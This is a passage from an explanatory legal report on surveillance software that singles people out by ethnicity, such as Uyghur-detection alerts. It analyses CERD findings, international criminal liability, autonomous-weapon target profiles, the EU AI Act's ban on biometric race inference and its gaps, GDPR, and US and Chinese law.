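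However, under paragraph 39, states need not apply the recommendation to activities that directly concern national security, although their existing human rights obligations still apply. Governments often justify ethnic surveillance on security grounds, so this exception could remove the new safeguards where people most need them. The recommendation also does not apply to St Petersburg's cameras, because Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022.

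### What CERD told China and other states

CERD reviewed China in August 2018, seven months after Huawei tested its Uyghur alert and two years before outsiders discovered the test. In its *Concluding observations on the combined fourteenth to seventeenth periodic reports of China* (2018), CERD expressed alarm at reports of mass surveillance that disproportionately targeted Uyghurs, including baseless police stops, phone scans at checkpoints and compulsory collection of DNA and iris scans. The observations do not mention face recognition.

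In paragraph 42, CERD told China to investigate all allegations of ethnic profiling and compensate the victims. It also recommended that the police record the ethnicity of everyone they stop, the reason for the stop and its outcome. It said that China must not base the collection or use of biometric data on ethnicity. A system that labels faces as Uyghur and then notifies the police breaks that rule.

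CERD asked China to report within a year on every recommendation in that paragraph except the one on biometric data, so China could leave its use of biometrics unexplained until its next full report, due in January 2023. The Chinese government's reply to CERD, *中国政府关于联合国消除种族歧视委员会结论性意见后续行动的答复材料* (2019), addresses only the seven recommendations CERD asked about. At the review, the CERD member responsible for follow-up had found most of China's answers "very defensive", according to UN Geneva (2018).

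In November 2022 CERD used its early-warning procedure to issue a decision on Xinjiang. It had issued only two such decisions in the previous four years, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva. Reuters reported that CERD cited a "lack of improvement" and called on China to review its laws on national security, counter-terrorism and minority rights. A Chinese spokesperson said that the decision "smears and slanders" the country. CERD also referred the situation to the UN's special adviser on the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect says this was CERD's first referral to the office responsible for preventing genocide.

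The referral seems to have achieved very little. In its *Oral statement to the 53rd session of the UN Human Rights Council* (2023), ISHR complained that the office had not even acknowledged the referral after seven months. ISHR later asked the office's new leaders what they planned to do about it, according to its *HRC58*. In February 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that he deplored the lack of follow-up on earlier recommendations to protect Uyghurs, according to AFP's *UN rights chief slams China’s failure to improve Uyghur rights* (2026). Meanwhile, in 2023, police in Shanghai's Xuhui district had published a tender for software to find Uyghurs.

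A Uyghur selected by an alert in Shanghai cannot bring a case like Williams Lecraft's to CERD or the Human Rights Committee, because China has neither accepted individual complaints to CERD nor ratified the covenant that the Human Rights Committee monitors. CERD urged China to do both in 2018. Another government could complain to CERD without China's consent, under a procedure that states first used that year.

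CERD has also raised racial profiling by police with democratic governments. In its general recommendation, CERD cites its findings on more than a dozen countries, including Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States. The Dutch findings came several years before the Roermond project and evidently did not prevent it. These governments at least face courts, journalists and opposition parties that can use the findings against them.

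### Persecution as an international crime

The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Persecution is one such crime, and individuals can be imprisoned for committing or aiding it. It is difficult to say what an engineer or executive must have intended to be guilty of aiding it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who aids persecution must know of the main perpetrator's discriminatory intent but need not share it. A company that builds a function called "Uyghur alert" for a police force carrying out mass detention would find it hard to deny that knowledge. Aiding is harder to prove under the International Criminal Court's statute, which requires that the help be given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so a supplier could argue that its only purpose was profit.

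The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies, and normally only for crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by one of its nationals. China, Russia, India and the United States are not members. The UN Security Council can refer other situations to the court, but China could veto a referral about Xinjiang. Prosecution is therefore a more realistic threat to a supplier who is a citizen of a member state, such as the Netherlands or Britain, than to the officials who ordered the system.

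### Target profiles in autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It uses sensors and software to compare people or objects with a target profile, a description of what it should attack. Ashwini K.P. warns that programmers could make such a profile discriminatory on purpose, and that apparently neutral criteria such as weight or heat could also produce biased results. She thinks existing criteria probably include race, but does not document a weapon that selects people by ethnicity. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, so using a weapon to kill civilians of one ethnic group would already be a crime. A new rule could also forbid states from developing or owning weapons that select people by ethnicity.

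As of November 2026, no international rule specifically prohibited target profiles based on ethnic traits. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade, and their experts have worked on a draft text, but they had not adopted a treaty by that date and disagree about whether any rules should be binding. At these talks in 2024, a group of states including Canada and Mexico submitted a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons, including racial bias. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, which would cover ethnic target profiles without having to define them.

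## What EU and national laws prohibit

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans software that infers people's race from their faces or voices. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and covers both suppliers and users. A company that violates it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United States and China have no equivalent ban and rely on more general rules about equality, police stops and personal data.

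### Five conditions

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. Somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system. The Act leaves out features that are inseparable from another commercial service and technically necessary for it, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face.
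3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Clothes and accessories, including scarves and crosses, do not count.
5. Its aim is to work out someone's race or another listed trait: religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation, sex life or membership of a trade union.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They advise authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

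A supplier probably cannot avoid the ban by reporting only totals, because the Commission's examples of individual categorisation include software that counts passers-by by age, gender and ethnicity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the same kind of software falls outside the ban, but this seems to misread the Commission's guidelines. St Petersburg's cameras produce district statistics, but the software must label individual faces before counting them, so a similar system in Paris would probably meet the third condition.

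### Does "race" include ethnicity?

The Act's list includes race but not ethnic origin, while EU data-protection law protects both. This matters for a Uyghur detector, because few people would call Uyghurs a race. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on "high-risk" systems, which are legal if they meet certain requirements. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft counts systems that categorise people by ethnic origin as high-risk. A supplier could therefore argue that its detector is high-risk but legal.

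This argument has weaknesses. The high-risk rules cover biometric categorisation only where the Act does not already ban it, so the draft does not show that ethnic labels are legal. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Timishev v. Russia* (2005) that ethnic discrimination is a form of racial discrimination. EU equality law also rejects theories that there are separate human races, so "race" in an EU statute can hardly mean a biological category. A supplier could still argue the point from the wording, and the Court of Justice has not settled the question.

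### The exception for datasets

The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", such as collections of images. The exception ends with an ambiguous phrase, "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which, read on its own, would let the police sort any biometric data by race.

The European Commission interprets the exception as covering only the labelling and filtering of datasets that the police lawfully hold. In its example, investigators sort images of child sexual abuse by age, gender, eye colour and scars to identify victims. The Commission gives no example of police sorting people by race. A force that ran an ethnicity filter over recorded street footage might still try to rely on the exception. A court should reject that argument, because otherwise the police could get round the ban by recording people and classifying them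 a minute later.

### Five cases

| Case | Biometric data? | Result under Article 5(1)(g) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alert for one ethnic group | Yes | Caught, if "race" includes ethnicity |
| Search by skin colour | Yes | Arguable |
| Search by headscarf | No | Outside |
| Ethnicity inferred from names | No | Outside |
| Bias audit of a face dataset | Yes | Outside, because of the dataset exception |

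The alert is the most clearly prohibited use. It labels people as they pass, so the exception for datasets does not apply. The supplier would break the law by selling it in the EU, and the police would break the law by switching it on.

If an officer types "Arab men" into a general video search tool that works from faces, the police force is using the tool in a banned way, even if the contract forbids such searches. The Commission expects suppliers of general systems to exclude banned uses in their terms, build in safeguards where feasible, and act if they learn that a customer is misusing the system. Blocked search terms and model refusals are therefore partly a matter of legal compliance in the EU. The ban also covers systems released free of charge under an open-source licence.

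The law is less clear about skin colour. The Commission says that a system which sorts people by skin or eye colour would not be prohibited, and doctors may need one to diagnose skin cancer. But Dahua's "skin color analytics" offered the values "yellow", "black" and "white", which are old racial categories rather than measurements of colour. A regulator could reasonably treat applying such labels as inferring race. The Future of Privacy Forum is also unsure how the law treats systems that make no explicit inference but allow similar outcomes.

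The ban does not cover a search for headscarves, even if the user wants to find Muslims, because a headscarf is clothing. It also does not cover a list of names sorted by ethnicity or a rule based on licence plates or postcodes. It can cover speech, since the Commission's examples of prohibited systems include one that claims to infer race from a voice. It probably does not cover Germany's dialect software, because that software infers a region of origin.

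The exception was meant to protect work such as bias audits, in which a developer may label faces by ethnic group to check that recruitment software does not disadvantage any group. The Act also does not apply to systems built solely for scientific research.

### Other EU rules that fill the gaps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much of what the ban does not. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or religious beliefs, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers processing that allows such information to be revealed. An employer who used a chatbot to label applicants' ethnicity from their names would therefore need one of the exceptions, even though names are not biometric data. A shop that searched its footage for headscarves to find Muslims would also need one.

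Police work on crime comes under a separate directive. Its Article 11(3) prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, which explicitly covers ethnic origin as well as race. This prohibition fits risk scores better than the AI Act's ban does, because it applies based on the result and doesn't require biometric data. However, "profiling" here means automated evaluation of a person, so an officer who picks someone out by appearance and then scans their face has not chosen them by profiling.

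Two other bans in the AI Act may catch some proxy systems:

- Article 5(1)(d) forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The car scores in Roermond come close to this. The police could reply that they scored cars, not people, or that some points came from a recorded link to theft.
- Article 5(1)(c) forbids some kinds of social scoring, including scores based on personal characteristics that lead to unjustified treatment. A benefits model that penalised foreign nationality might qualify if it evaluated people over a period of time.

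EU equality law also forbids ethnic discrimination in employment, education, social protection and housing, whether or not anyone uses AI. A landlord who uses software to reject applicants because of their ethnicity breaks this law even if the software itself is legal. The main directive does not generally cover policing. It also excludes different treatment based on nationality, which limits its use against the Dutch childcare-benefit model.

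National courts can go further. In February 2023 an appeals court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch border police could not use ethnicity even as one factor when choosing travellers to check.

### Selling outside the EU

The AI Act does not stop a European company from exporting a system it could not sell at home. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, "placing on the market" means making a system available on the EU market for the first time, and "putting into service" likewise refers to use in the EU. A French company that sold a system for detecting Uyghurs only to the Shanghai police would apparently do neither.

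The Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so building the detector in France would not by itself break the ban. The exemption does not cover testing the detector on people in a French street.

A French company that ran the detector itself from Paris could be using a banned system, because the AI Act covers users based in the EU. The GDPR would also apply to any faces it processed as part of its work there, wherever the people lived. A company can avoid both problems by supplying software that only the customer runs. EU export controls can require a licence for some surveillance technology, but they do not automatically forbid the export of systems that Article 5 bans.

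### Enforcement so far

No fines under Article 5(1)(g) were known as of early December 2026. For the first 18 months, few authorities were in place to impose one. EU countries had to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026.

The enforcement rules for the bans began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The lack of fines is therefore almost no evidence of how many companies comply. Most of the countries in the Commission's consultation saw no need to change the list of bans, and they pointed out that they had little practical experience with it.

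Anyone can complain to the national authority, even if a system has not affected them, which is useful because someone flagged by a camera may never find out. The EU's AI Office supervises systems built on a general model from the same supplier, such as a large AI company's chatbot. National authorities remain mainly responsible for police systems, according to the law firm Cooley.

### What changed in 2026

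EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(g) unchanged. They added bans, effective 2 December, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission announced that day, in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, that it had already asked Apple, Google and Meta for information about such apps under another law.

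The new bans are stricter on suppliers than Article 5(1)(g) in one respect. A supplier can break them without intending its system to produce such images, if that result is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mentions refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Article 5(1)(g) has no such clause, and the Commission asks for similar precautions against ethnic inference only in its non-binding guidelines.

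The AI Act's new Article 4a lets more companies and public bodies use sensitive data, including ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only suppliers of high-risk systems to do this. Organisations using this data must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. If someone checks that these conditions are met, they make it harder to turn an audit's ethnic labels into a list of targets.

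Lawmakers also postponed the duties for high-risk biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities can have until August 2030, according to Cooley. If a court decided that ethnic categorisation was high-risk rather than prohibited, a supplier to the police could have years before it had to meet the Act's safety requirements.

### The United States

The US Constitution requires federal, state and local authorities to give people equal protection of the laws. When an authority explicitly classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the authority to show that it has a compelling reason and that the classification is narrowly tailored to it. A police alert for one ethnic group would very probably fail this test.

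Proxies are much harder to challenge. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more, and that the victim has to prove a discriminatory purpose. A score like Roermond's would therefore be harder to challenge in an American court than under the UN convention's "purpose or effect" test, unless an internal document revealed the purpose.

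American courts have also allowed broad searches based on a suspect's description. In 1992 a woman in the small city of Oneonta, New York, told police that a young Black man had attacked her. The police obtained a list of the local university's Black male students and tried to question all of them, then stopped more than 200 non-white people in the city. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that this was not a racial classification, because the police had acted on the description. The same reasoning could allow police to use cameras to search for every Black man in a district after a crime.

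The Fourth Amendment requires police to have reasonable suspicion before they stop someone. In July 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles barred immigration agents from stopping people solely because of any combination of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a particular kind of place, and doing a particular kind of work. On 8 September the Supreme Court suspended that order in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, with three justices dissenting.

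The majority gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, said that ethnicity alone cannot justify a stop but can be a "relevant factor" alongside others. He also doubted that the plaintiffs could seek an order against future stops, since they could not show that agents would probably stop them again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the government could now seize anyone who looked Latino, spoke Spanish and seemed to have a low-paid job.

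Kavanaugh's approach would fit a risk score that uses ethnicity as one input among many, but CERD's phrase "to any degree" rules out such a score. His opinion does not bind other courts, and the order did not decide whether the stops were legal. In a December 2025 footnote in another case, *Trump v. Illinois*, he wrote that officers must not base immigration stops inside the country on race or ethnicity. The Los Angeles court barred ethnic stops again in October 2026, and the government has appealed.

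These rulings concern the stop that usually comes before a face scan. They don't decide whether agents may scan faces with an app such as Mobile Fortify. If an alert that flagged people by ethnicity never led to a stop, those people would have to challenge it on equal-protection grounds.

US federal law forbids landlords and employers from selecting people by race or national origin, whether or not they use AI. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting face templates, but its law exempts state and local government.

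### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. It treats biometric data and religious beliefs as sensitive, and companies that rely on consent to process such data must obtain it separately. The law does not list ethnicity as sensitive, but its definition is broad enough to include it. Companies can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover.

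Chinese law requires cameras that identify people in public places to be necessary for public security and clearly signposted. Security is therefore the main purpose for which the law permits the kind of system that Chinese police have used to look for Uyghurs. State bodies do not need consent to use personal data when their legal duties require it, and they do not have to inform people if doing so would obstruct those duties.

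More detailed rules on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. Companies must assess the risks before using it, offer another way to verify identity if it would serve the same purpose, and register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people. These rules protect people against intrusive employers and housing estates.

China's facial recognition rules do little to prevent ethnic selection. A 2023 draft would have banned anyone from using facial recognition to analyse a person's race, ethnicity or religion, except with consent, in emergencies, or where national or public security required it. The final rules omit this ban. They also define facial recognition as a way of identifying individuals, so they may not cover software that only labels a face "Uyghur". They exempt research and algorithm training.

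The Cyberspace Administration issued these rules together with the Ministry of Public Security, which had proposed Uyghur detection in a draft standard. Even the abandoned draft article would have given the police an exception for security.

### When the state does the selecting

Domestic bans are weakest against governments, which write the exceptions and often control the people who enforce the rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. It still covers ordinary policing and products sold for both purposes, but the European Commission accepts that an intelligence agency, or a company working for one, may use a covered product for national security without following the Act. The Act therefore might not apply when an intelligence service uses an alert that flags people by ethnicity, even if the same alert is illegal for the police. Human rights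 law would still apply.

The threat of a fine is also weaker for public bodies, because each EU country decides whether, and how far, its authorities can fine them under the Act. Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice policy, may decide not to apply the ban to its police.

A ban can have little effect without independent enforcement, as China shows. Its 2015 counter-terrorism law forbids discrimination based on ethnicity or religion in counter-terrorism work, yet the police have openly asked suppliers for software to find Uyghurs. If a state body breaks China's data-protection law, its own superiors are responsible for ordering it to stop and disciplining its staff.

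In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority, an independent regulator, fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for using nationality in its childcare-benefit model. The regulator could demand the files, and the government could not overrule its findings. But the fine came too late to help the affected families, and the tax authority paid it with public money.
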